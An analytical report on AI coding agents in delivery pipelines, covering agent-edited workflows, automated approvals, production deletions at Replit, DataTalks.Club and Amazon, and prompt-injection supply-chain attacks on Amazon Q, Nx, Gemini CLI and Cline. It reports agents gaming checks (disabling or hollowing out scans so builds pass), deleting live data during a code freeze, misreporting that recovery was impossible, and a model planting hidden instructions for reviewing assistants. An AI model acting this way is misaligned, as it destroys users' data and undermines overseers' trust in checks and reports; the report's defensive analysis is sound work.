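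The share of pull requests that change pipeline files is more useful for judging the risk, because one edited line can alter a whole pipeline. In Ghaleb's analysis of merge rates, 2,383 of 33,580 pull requests changed these files, or about one in 14. At that rate, a team that merged ten agent pull requests a day could expect several pipeline changes a week.

Projects merged 67.77% of the pull requests that changed a pipeline and 71.80% of the others. Ghaleb also examined 99,930 completed workflow runs. They succeeded 75.59% of the time when the pull request changed an Actions file and 74.87% of the time when it did not, a difference small enough to be chance. The results varied more between agents:

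| Agent | Merged, with pipeline changes | Merged, without | Successful runs, with pipeline changes | Successful runs, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 77.0% | 82.9% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| Devin | 63.4% | 52.5% | 83.2% | 81.3% |
| Claude Code | 61.0% | 58.9% | 78.4% | 72.4% |
| Cursor | 60.0% | 65.7% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Copilot | 58.7% | 40.9% | 74.8% | 68.8% |

For three of the five agents, projects merged pipeline changes more often than other work, so the lower overall merge rate for pipeline changes is weak evidence that reviewers were stricter about them. The lower rate may come largely from Codex, which had the highest merge rates but changed YAML files least often, and so probably contributed a smaller share of the pipeline changes than of other work.

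Codex also had the lowest rate of successful runs, so a high merge rate does not mean that an agent's code passes its checks. The agents worked on different projects and tasks, so these rates are not a fair comparison of their abilities. Some agents may also have let programmers discard bad work before opening a pull request, and Ghaleb could count only submitted work.

The data also comes from before GitHub's agent could respond to schedules or push to other people's pull requests, and before the rapid growth in 2026. It shows that agents were already changing pipelines in 2025, and that those changes did not cause obviously more failed runs than the agents' other work. Ghaleb analysed only the agents' pull requests, so his results can't show whether agents did better or worse than programmers.

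### Why a passing build can mislead

A successful run is good evidence that a workflow file is valid and that its commands work, but not that a change to the workflow is safe, because the changed workflow also determines whether the run succeeds.

Suppose a pipeline fails because a scan finds a password in the code. An agent can make the pipeline pass by removing the password, or by adding `continue-on-error: true` to the scan so that GitHub Actions continues even when the scan fails. Both changes would count as successes under Ghaleb's measure, even though the second leaves the password in the code and allows later leaks through.

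Branch rules can block the most obvious version of this, in which the agent deletes the scan. If a team requires a result from the scan, GitHub won't merge the change until it receives one. But an agent could keep the scan's name and replace its contents with a command that always succeeds, so GitHub would receive a passing result from the expected check.

A run on a pull request may also skip the most important part of the workflow, because teams often allow release steps to run only on the main branch. If an agent breaks a step that stops faulty releases, the mistake might have no effect until a release goes wrong after the merge.

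Excess permissions are even harder to detect because they don't make anything fail. A workflow that only needs to read the code runs just as well with a credential that can also change it. Every later run then has the extra permissions, which could make an attack through the pipeline much more damaging.

A better test would check that the pipeline still rejects bad changes. A team could keep a few faulty examples, such as a file with a fake password and a program with a broken test, and run them through both the old and the new workflow. If the old one rejects an example and the new one accepts it, the change has weakened a check. The test doesn't detect excess permissions, so someone would still have to compare the workflows' permissions separately.

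### Approving and merging without a person

In May 2026, Barnes and colleagues reported that none of the systems they examined, from companies including GitHub, GitLab, Google and Datadog, let an agent change pipeline rules without human approval. Most of these tools could diagnose a failure and propose a fix, but a person still decided whether to merge it. The paper was not a systematic review, and company documentation may be incomplete or shaped by marketing. Even so, vendors have little reason to hide a major new capability they want to sell.

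GitHub has since let agents do more of the work between writing a change and merging it. GitHub's Copilot desktop app, launched in June, includes a feature called Agent Merge. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* describes how Agent Merge follows a pull request's checks and required reviews and tries to repair failing checks. In November 2026, GitHub documented that the app's agent can also address reviewers' comments and merge the pull request as soon as the rules allow. A person has to turn the feature on for that pull request, and it then works in the background.

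The person may therefore agree to the merge before the agent has written the final code. Branch rules that cancel old approvals when new commits arrive are then more important, because without them the agent's last fixes might go unread.

GitHub also expanded the role of its automated reviewer. GitHub (2026) announced on 27 August that Copilot could automatically review pull requests written by bots, including its own cloud agent. Five days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a preview feature that lets Copilot's approval count towards the number a repository requires. The feature is off by default, but administrators can turn it on and limit it to certain files. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they do a human reviewer's under the same feature.

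If a repository requires one approval and an administrator allows Copilot to approve every file, including workflow files, Copilot could provide the only approval for a change to the pipeline itself. The administrator would have approved this arrangement in advance, but no person would need to approve that particular change. The announcement contains no exception for workflow files or for pull requests opened by Copilot's own agent.

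GitHub's defaults still fit what Barnes and colleagues found. A person must turn on Copilot's approvals, and according to the April documentation, a person also had to mark the cloud agent's draft pull requests as ready and merge them. However, customers can now choose settings that the finding doesn't cover. A cautious team could let Copilot approve changes to documentation but require a person to approve changes to workflow files, tests, database migrations and infrastructure code. Tests need human approval because an agent can weaken the pipeline by changing what a test checks, without touching the workflow files.

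Two AI reviews may also provide less protection than they seem to, because an agent and a reviewer that use the same or similar models may miss the same mistakes. If each misses 10% of errors, both would miss 1% if their mistakes were independent, but 10% if they always missed the same ones. A test that runs the code is a better second check, because it doesn't depend on a model detecting the problem.

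### Whether software delivery became less reliable

Faster coding could make releases less reliable by sending more changes through the same tests and reviewers. Agents could also make releases more reliable by repairing failures quickly and writing tests that people would have skipped. The available industry data is too broad to show which effect is larger.

DORA, a Google research programme, surveys people who work in software. Its 2025 survey linked greater use of AI to higher throughput, meaning that teams delivered changes faster and more often. It also linked AI use to higher instability, meaning more failed releases and more unplanned work to repair them. Few respondents used agent mode, so the result mostly concerns assistants that suggest code or answer questions. The survey also can't establish the cause, because teams under pressure to release quickly might both adopt AI sooner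 and make more mistakes.

CircleCI, which sells pipeline services, found in its 2026 data from customers' pipelines that the success rate on main branches fell to a five-year low, then recovered by August. A failure on the main branch often means that a problem got past the checks on the pull request, or that two changes worked separately but not together. Both could become more common as agents produce more code.

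However, CircleCI did not isolate the effect of agents. Its customers and their tests may have changed over the same period. The recovery also came while agent use on GitHub was growing rapidly, which is hard to explain if agents were steadily making code less reliable. Teams may have adapted by improving their tests, or the agents may have improved. CircleCI also benefits commercially if customers believe AI-written code needs better pipelines.

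A failed pipeline run does not necessarily harm anyone, and it can prevent an outage if the tests stop a faulty change before release. A rise in failed runs could mean that agents write worse code, that teams have added stricter tests, or both.

Studies that compare projects before and after they adopt an agent can give better evidence of the agent's effects. Robbes and colleagues describe one such study, by He and colleagues, of projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The projects produced code faster in the first two months, but their code became more complex over time and automatic scans raised more warnings about it. Those warnings don't show that outages increased, and the study covered an early agent. Individual failures, such as the outages at Amazon, can show how an agent's access contributed to harm, but not whether agents have made failures more common.

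Barnes and colleagues propose measuring how often an agent's repair causes a new fault, how often the original problem returns, and how often people have to intervene. A company could collect the same figures for agents and programmers on similar tasks to see whether agents are worse. It would also need to track changes after release, since the most serious mistakes may pass every check in the pipeline.

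## Production failures under inherited permissions, July 2025 to March 2026

GitHub's cloud agent works on a temporary machine, and its changes go through a pull request before they reach customers. The agents in three well-known failures instead ran with the permissions of people or apps that could already change live systems, so their commands took effect there immediately. In two cases, the people affected published their own accounts. The third failure happened inside Amazon, which disagrees with some of its employees about the cause.

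### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Replit sells a platform where people build and run apps by describing what they want to an AI agent, a practice called *vibe coding*. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of the software business community SaaStr, used it to build an app around a database of business contacts. He posted about the experiment on X as he went.

According to SaaStr, Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes. Companies often enforce such a *code freeze* with a pipeline setting that blocks merges or releases. Replit had no way to enforce one, so Lemkin could only send the agent messages, including eleven warnings in capital letters. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

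The agent could do this because Replit used one database for previews, tests and the live app, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The credential that let the agent test the app therefore also let it delete the real data. Lemkin had not realised that the database was shared.

It is less clear why the agent ran the commands. Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked after its database queries returned nothing. This is weak evidence, because the model produced the explanation after the event, in answer to leading questions. Tom's Hardware quotes one that asked whether it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze". A log of the agent's commands would be better evidence. Still, empty results are a plausible trigger, because in a test database they often mean that the setup has failed, and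 the normal remedy is to wipe and rebuild the database.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that reverses database changes, and Lemkin did recover the data. According to SaaStr, the false answer nearly prevented the recovery. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have had nothing to base its answer on. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim next time.

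Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and called this "unacceptable". The company began giving each app separate development and production databases. An app finds its database through a setting called `DATABASE_URL`. In the agent's sessions, this setting now points to the development database, so the same commands would now delete test data. In the published app, it points to the production database.

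Replit also improved its restore feature and announced a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not carry them out. SaaStr doubted that this mode would amount to a real code freeze.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses on data and machine learning. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code and Terraform to move a new project's website to AWS. He described what went wrong in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* and in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

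The failure depended on Terraform's *state file*, which records what Terraform has already created and links each item in the team's files to a real resource, such as a particular database in an AWS account. Terraform does not search the whole account for resources that match the files, so if the state file is missing, it plans to create everything again. The command `terraform destroy` deletes whatever the state file lists.

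Grigorev's two accounts give this sequence:

1. The agent advised him to keep the new website in a separate Terraform project. He added it to the one that ran his course platform instead, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had recently changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips approval prompts, so it started creating them before he had worked out why. He stopped it, but some duplicates already existed.
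3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, to leave production alone and to show him a list first. It began removing them with AWS's command-line tool.
4. Meanwhile he copied the Terraform folder from his old laptop and told the agent about the archive, so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the new state file with the production one. Grigorev didn't notice.
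5. The agent then proposed using `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run.

The agent's argument would have been correct before it unpacked the archive, because the state file then listed only the duplicates. Because the command ran after the unpacking, it deleted the course platform's database, network, servers and load balancers.

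The missing state file led to the duplicates, but it could not have caused the deletion by itself, because `terraform destroy` can't delete resources that Terraform has no record of. Production became vulnerable when the correct file was back in place. Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop and left out this step, which was the most important one.

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev expected to restore it from the previous night's backup, but AWS had deleted the automated backups along with the database. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a copy that he could not see from his own account. They restored the database from it about a day after the deletion. He wrote that without this copy, the data from older courses would have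 been permanently lost.

Grigorev blames himself, not Claude, because he saw the final command and did not stop it. But he told Rootly that he would not have made this mistake by hand, since he would have known what it meant to put the production state in that folder and then run `destroy`. He understood the danger, but he had delegated the work and did not see the step in the agent's session that replaced the file.

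### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon uses internally and sells to customers. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let it change a system behind Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track cloud spending. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours.

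The public accounts are vague about the task. Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault* describes it as fixing a minor bug, but other summaries of the same report mention only "certain changes". The task affects how bad the agent's choice looks. Engineers often delete and rebuild a test environment because it is quicker than diagnosing it. In production, the service stays down until the rebuild is finished, which is out of proportion to a minor bug.

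Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*. But the engineer reportedly had unusually broad permissions, and Amazon's systems treated the agent as an extension of that engineer, so Kiro could make the change without anyone else's approval.

In a rebuttal published on 20 February 2026, Amazon confirmed that an interruption had affected Cost Explorer in one of its 39 regions and said no customer had contacted the company about it. Compute, storage and databases were unaffected. Amazon called the interruption "brief" but did not say how long it lasted or how engineers restored the service. In a separate statement quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS described the affected region as one of two in mainland China, which gives a better idea of the effect on customers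 there.

The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

### User error or AI error

Amazon attributed the December interruption to "user error, not AI error", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon considered it a coincidence that an AI tool was involved.

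There is a good argument for this position. Access controls exist because anyone who uses a system can make mistakes. A tired engineer or a faulty script with the same role could also have deleted the environment. Narrowing the role's permissions protects against all three, while improving Kiro's judgement reduces only the risk from Kiro. A company that blamed the model might also leave the excessive permissions in place while it waited for a better model.

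The employees argue that permissions only make a mistake possible. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had "let the AI resolve an issue without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable", according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*. A company can give an experienced engineer broad permissions partly because it expects the engineer to know which ones not to use. Brent Ellis, an analyst at Forrester, told Tech Brew (2026) that an AI will use whatever access it has to reach its goal. If he is right, permissions that were reasonable for the engineer became unsafe once the agent inherited them.

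These explanations are compatible. On the reported facts, the interruption required both a role that allowed the deletion and an agent that chose to carry it out. Amazon is right that the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand, but that does not make it equally likely. Suppose an engineer with this role would wrongly delete a live environment once in 100,000 tasks, and an agent once in 10,000. Giving the work to the agent would then cause ten times as many outages with the same permissions. If the agent's rate were lower than the engineer's, there would be fewer outages. Amazon has not published either error rate.

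"User error" could also refer to several people's decisions. Someone configured the role, someone let Kiro work under it, and managers set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI for coding every week. That goal made it more likely that an agent would eventually run with excessive permissions. If Amazon's rules were meant to give agents all the permissions of the engineers using them, the rules were wrong as well as one person's settings.

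Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access rather than only correcting one role. This suggests that it considered one person's authority insufficient protection, whatever tool that person was using.

### Which single change would have been enough

In each case, one change could have prevented the deletion or greatly reduced the harm. Some would have protected against far more than others.

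| Failure | Change | Likely effect | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A separate development database | The agent deletes only test data | A faulty release damages live data |
| DataTalks.Club | A state file stored online and shared between laptops | Terraform creates no duplicates, so nobody needs to clean up | A later `terraform destroy` deletes production |
| DataTalks.Club | A separate Terraform project for the new site | The two sites no longer share a state file | The agent deletes the course platform through AWS directly |
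| DataTalks.Club | Deletion protection on the database | AWS refuses to delete the database | The agent deletes other resources, or turns the protection off |
| DataTalks.Club | A backup stored independently of the database | Grigorev restores the data himself, without waiting for AWS | The site still goes down |
| Kiro | A role that cannot delete the production environment | AWS refuses the deletion | The agent makes other harmful changes that the role allows |
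| Kiro | Approval by a second person | A reviewer may stop the deletion | The reviewer makes the same mistake as the agent |

Separating the databases is the best choice for Replit. A model that followed instructions more reliably would also have helped, but Lemkin's eleven emphatic warnings had already failed.

For DataTalks.Club, deletion protection would have saved the database, the one thing Grigorev could not rebuild. He recreated the network and servers fairly quickly while he waited for AWS. He has since turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to online storage and created independent backups. A nightly job also restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query on it to check that the backup works. He described moving the state file as the most important change. That would have prevented this particular sequence, but it does not stop someone from mistakenly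 running `terraform destroy` on the correct state file.

An approval prompt might not have prevented the deletion, because Grigorev saw the proposed command and agreed with it. A list of what Terraform was about to delete would have been more useful, provided he read it. Afterward, he stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He now reviews each plan and runs the commands himself.

A narrower role is the safest choice for Kiro because it would have worked whether the main problem was the engineer's settings or the agent's judgement. But it protects production only if the agent can't find a more powerful credential. An agent at the software company PocketOS found one in April 2026.

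### Amazon's retail outages, March 2026

Three months after the Cost Explorer interruption, Amazon's shopping site had a much larger failure. From the afternoon of 5 March 2026, customers could not check out, see prices or open their account details. Reports on Downdetector, a website where users report outages, peaked at about 22,000 and fell below 650 after roughly six hours, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Reporting is voluntary, so the number of affected customers was probably much higher. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment".

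The following Tuesday, Amazon's retail engineers discussed this and other recent failures at their weekly operations meeting. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported on a briefing note for the meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" whose characteristics included a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which the company had not fully established safeguards. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff to attend the meeting, which is normally optional.

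Amazon responded on 11 March with a second public correction. It confirmed that the meeting had covered several outages from a single week, but said they were unrelated. In one, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had then let the mistake spread further than they should have. The company said none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS.

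Other details come only from press reports about internal documents:

- Four high-severity incidents hit the retail site in one week. An early version of the meeting document named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, and someone deleted that reference before the meeting. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, attributes both points to the Financial Times.
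- On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times when they added items to their carts. Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders, and an internal review named its AI assistant, Q, as "one of the primary contributors", according to Business Insider's *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*.
- Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical retail systems, The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports. Engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before releasing them, according to NDTV.

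Some of these reports conflict with Amazon's account less than they seem to. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need senior approval for AI-assisted changes, and Amazon denied introducing any such rule for engineers who use AI tools. A requirement for two reviews of every change to a critical system would be consistent with that denial, because it would apply whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

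The accounts of AI's role on 2 March are harder to reconcile. Amazon said that the cause of its one AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI". Neither account establishes whether this was the incident that the internal review linked to Q. If it was, Amazon described the tool more favourably in public than in its own review. The two accounts could still agree on what happened, since bad advice and weak limits on the engineer's change could both have contributed, but they would differ over which to call the cause.

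On Amazon's account, this failure also differed in kind from the other three. The AI tool gave advice and a person acted on it, so it was working as an assistant, not an agent. Removing the tool's permissions would have made no difference, but limiting how far one engineer's change could spread would have helped, whoever or whatever suggested the change. Consistent with this, Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* lists bypassed authorisation requirements and inadequate safeguards on control systems among the causes Treadwell identified.

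### What incident counts can show

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures, including the OECD, an intergovernmental body, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Their collections help people find cases and notice recurring causes, but are much less useful for measuring how often agents fail.

Deciding what to count is difficult because a simple count of incident database entries would treat them all as equally well established. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes outages at both the online store and AWS to AI-assisted code, but Amazon denies that AI-written code caused any of the March outages or that AWS was involved. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", although both sides agree that the permissions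 in place allowed them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* more carefully presents the competing accounts as reported claims.

Many failures probably never become public. Lemkin and Grigorev chose to write about theirs, and the Kiro case became known because employees spoke to a newspaper. A company that restores a database from a backup has little reason to tell anyone. Dramatic failures also attract more coverage than small ones, so the published cases are not a representative sample.

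Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate, because no company publishes how many actions its agents take. Suppose agents wrongly deleted ten production databases in a year. That would be one deletion per million actions if they took ten million actions on production systems, and one per billion if they took ten billion.

Growth in use also makes trends hard to interpret, because incidents could rise even while agents become safer. If agents' access to production grew as fast as their pull requests on GitHub did between March and September 2026, incidents could rise sixfold in six months with no change in the risk of each action.

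These counts also don't show whether agents are more dangerous than the people and programs they replace. In October 2025, a bug in AWS's conventional automation software caused a 15-hour outage that disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, according to Engadget. That outage did far more damage than the Cost Explorer interruption, but one outage of each kind is too few to compare the risks.

Amazon told The Register that it had seen no "compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools". Amazon is better placed than most companies to check this, because it has its own records of both changes and outages. A fair comparison would have to consider that agents might get easier work, and count cases where a person stopped an agent just in time, as Grigorev did when he interrupted the first Terraform run.

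Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Tech Brew that the standard for AI code should be the human error rate. He also warned that errors could become more widespread if the large cloud companies all relied on the same AI coding platform. An average failure rate would not measure that risk.

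## Attacks on delivery pipelines through agents, 2025 to 2026

An attacker who controls what an agent reads can deliberately cause damage similar to what agents did by accident at Replit, DataTalks.Club and Amazon. In most public projects on GitHub, anyone can open an issue or propose a change, so an agent that sorts issues or repairs failed builds has to read what strangers write. If the agent also has a credential for changing the code or publishing a release, a stranger who gains control of the agent can use that credential.

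### How text becomes an instruction

In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads during its work, and the agent follows them. The attacker doesn't have to talk to the agent or log in to the company's systems. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this agent hijacking, and gives emails, websites and code repositories as examples of the material. Barnes and colleagues warn that in a pipeline, a crafted log message or error could steer an agent that repairs builds. The attacker might also be another agent. In a UK cyber test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 planted hidden instructions for coding assistants that might review its pull request, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

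A model can't reliably separate data from instructions because the harness sends it both as one sequence of text. Labels mark where the user's request or a tool's output begins, and developers train models to give some parts priority over others. But this training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the labels, and nothing outside the model enforces them.

Databases have a similar weakness, but it has a dependable fix that has no equivalent in language models. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor can type something that the database will run. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as part of the command.

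An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in a file, because many are legitimate. A bug report may include instructions for running a test that reproduces a crash, and a setup guide consists mostly of commands. The agent has to judge which instructions its user would want it to follow, and an attacker can write text that misleads it. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

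### Permissions that grow inside a pipeline

Goel analyses agents in the cloud on the assumption that the agent has no harmful aims, that attackers can influence only what it reads, and that the surrounding software works as designed. Even then, he finds six kinds of risk:

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability–intent mismatch | An agent that only needs to edit files also has a shell |
| Ambient authority leakage | While reading a stranger's code, an agent uses cloud credentials that happen to be in its environment |
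| Indirect secret exposure | A pipeline step fails and prints a key in its error log |
| State persistence and propagation | An agent changes a settings file that affects later releases |
| Prompt injection | A comment in the code contains an instruction to delete files, and the agent follows it |
| Composition and chaining | An agent copies text from a file the attacker controls into one that the attacker could not otherwise change |

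Goel uses the term *privilege amplification* for an agent's ability to start workflows that have stronger credentials than its own. The agent can write the script that a workflow runs, then read any secrets that appear in the log. It may also bypass an approval normally required before deployment by starting several workflows in turn.

Goel's experiment with GPT-5.1 suggests that taking secrets away from an agent works better than filtering what it reads. In nine of ten runs, the agent followed instructions planted in a repository file and leaked secrets. With a content filter, it did so in five of ten. With so few runs, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven even if the filter did nothing. The filter also added almost 54 minutes to the running time, because the agent kept trying to work around the filtered text. Removing secrets from the environment added only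 23 seconds, and it had stopped every leak in Goel's other scenario.

### Amazon Q and Nx

In July 2025 an attacker added destructive code to Amazon Q Developer, AWS's AI extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. AWS's build service, CodeBuild, automatically built pull requests from outsiders, which meant running their code. Through one of these builds, the attacker extracted the access token that CodeBuild held for the project's GitHub repository (AWS, 2025). AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the token had inappropriate permissions, which let the attacker commit code to the repository. The release process then automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

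Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code* says the code was supposed to call Amazon Q's command-line agent on the user's computer. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) reports that the code's author meant it to delete files and cloud resources. A syntax error stopped it. AWS described the code as "unsuccessful in executing", while the security company Wiz wrote in *CodeBreach* that it executed on users' machines but failed. Both accounts can be true if the extension started the code and the error then prevented it from doing anything.

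AWS said the error had protected customers' systems, but did not say in its bulletins how many people installed the release. AWS revoked the token, withdrew the release and published version 1.85.0. It also advised CodeBuild customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically, because code in a build can access anything in the build's environment.

A month later, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool with about six million installs a week. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* traces the attack to a workflow that checked the titles of pull requests. The workflow did not separate titles from its own shell commands, so it would run commands contained in a title. An old default setting also gave the workflow a GitHub token that could change the repository. GitHub had made the default read-only in February 2023, but only for new repositories. The attackers used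 this access to steal the token Nx used to publish releases on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages.

The malicious versions were available for four hours on 26 August 2025. On computers that installed them, a script searched for passwords and keys, tried to use AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded its findings to public GitHub repositories. StepSecurity, a pipeline security company, called this the first known case of malware using programmers' AI command-line tools. Such a tool could help a thief because it can explore an unfamiliar computer with the programmer's permissions, while an ordinary script finds secrets only where its author expected them. The malware was already running and could instruct the tools directly, as a user would, so this was not indirect prompt injection.

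The stolen data appeared in more than 1,400 public repositories, according to TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak*. BeyondMachines reports that Wiz found over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens in the data, along with dozens of valid cloud and npm credentials. Two days after the release, attackers were already using leaked credentials in a second wave of attacks.

Nx has since stopped using npm tokens. It publishes only through its pipeline, and each release needs manual approval. Pull requests from outsiders can't start the pipeline until someone approves them.

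### Agents that sort incoming issues

In December 2025 the security company Aikido reported a weakness that depended on agents. Many projects had added AI tools to their workflows to label issues, summarise long discussions or suggest fixes. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman describes workflows that inserted text from issues, pull requests or commits directly into an agent's prompt and also gave the agent powerful tools and credentials.

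One of these workflows used a Gemini model to sort incoming issues in Google's repository for its terminal agent, Gemini CLI. The model's environment contained a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token with write access. The model could run only a few commands, but they were enough to post secrets publicly. Aikido demonstrated this on a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

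Aikido said that at least five Fortune 500 companies had the same kind of flaw, but it did not report that anyone had exploited the flaw. Aikido sells a scanner for such flaws. According to CyberScoop, it withheld some of its evidence while working with affected companies, so outsiders can't check the count.

The standard workflows for Claude Code and Codex were safer by default because they ran only for people with write access, but a project could remove this restriction with a single setting. When Aikido tested Claude Code with the restriction removed, an attacker who could start the workflow could almost always leak a privileged GitHub token.

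Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, used this setting. On 21 December 2025 it added a workflow in which Claude analysed incoming issues and could run shell commands. Cline later wrote in its *Post-mortem* that this was equivalent to giving every GitHub user access to a shell.

The workflow could only read the code and edit issues. But it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the nightly release workflow, which had Cline's publishing credentials. Someone who hijacked the agent could use the cache to get their own code into the release workflow. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline did not respond until he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the workflows within half an hour. It also replaced its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token, leaving the exposed one active.

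On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only addition was a script that installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent. The release was available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) confirms that Cline's editor extensions were unaffected. StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The harm was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software, but someone could have used the same token to publish something like the Nx malware.

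Cline published a corrected version, revoked the token and audited every release since December. It has stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and workflows with publishing credentials no longer use the cache. In its account, Cline explains how an attacker could have obtained the token, but doesn't identify the attacker or a particular issue that contained the injection. Khan found signs of compromise in the nightly workflows, which makes the route Cline describes the most likely one.

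According to BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*, researchers reported between October 2025 and February 2026 that text on GitHub could hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot's agent when they ran in GitHub Actions. Anthropic released a fix in November, and a fix for Copilot followed in March. In *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), AWS acknowledged that both tools had prompt injection flaws that involved running commands without a person's confirmation.

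### Whether these were ordinary pipeline mistakes

Excessive permissions, automatic builds of strangers' code and long-lived publishing tokens were dangerous before agents existed, and most of the fixes for these attacks were standard. Similar flaws still occur without agents. In January 2026, AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) disclosed that faulty filters could have let an outsider gain administrative permissions over four of the company's open-source repositories.

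A flaw in an AI product may have nothing to do with the model. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes how the software behind Amazon Q's plugins could run commands from a malicious project's settings files once the user had opened and trusted the project. A model that resisted every injection would not have prevented this, because the plugin software ran the commands itself. SC Media reports that the flaw could have exposed the user's cloud credentials, and that AWS released a patch on 12 May, about three weeks after learning of it.

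The four main cases combine old and new weaknesses in different proportions:

| Case | What did not depend on an agent | What did |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Theft of the token and the tampered release | The planned deletion, which called Amazon Q's agent |
| Nx | Theft of the tokens, the malicious release and the script's own search | The attempt to use AI tools |
| Gemini CLI workflow | Credentials that were too powerful for sorting issues | A way for the text of an issue to reach them |
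| Cline | The shared cache and the failure to revoke the token | The way into the triage workflow |

The Amazon Q and Nx attacks could have happened without agents, because attackers who control a release can delete files or steal passwords with ordinary code. The Gemini CLI flaw and the Cline compromise relied on an agent. A conventional program for labelling issues treats their text as data, and programmers know how to stop a shell from running that text as a command. Google's workflow already included this precaution, which might have prevented the Nx attack, but the Gemini model could still read the text and follow instructions in it.

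The comparison with ordinary misconfigurations is therefore useful for choosing remedies, but it understates what agents change. An agent that sorts issues is most useful when strangers can start it and it has the tools to investigate their reports, so teams have a practical reason to choose this dangerous combination. Still, hijacking the agent was not enough to produce Cline's bad release. If Cline had revoked the right token on 9 February, the attacker could not have used it eight days later.

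### How often models resist

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection, although the results depend heavily on the test. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition in which attackers tried to hijack an agent without the user noticing, across 41 scenarios involving coding, other tools and computer use. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that no model resisted every attack.

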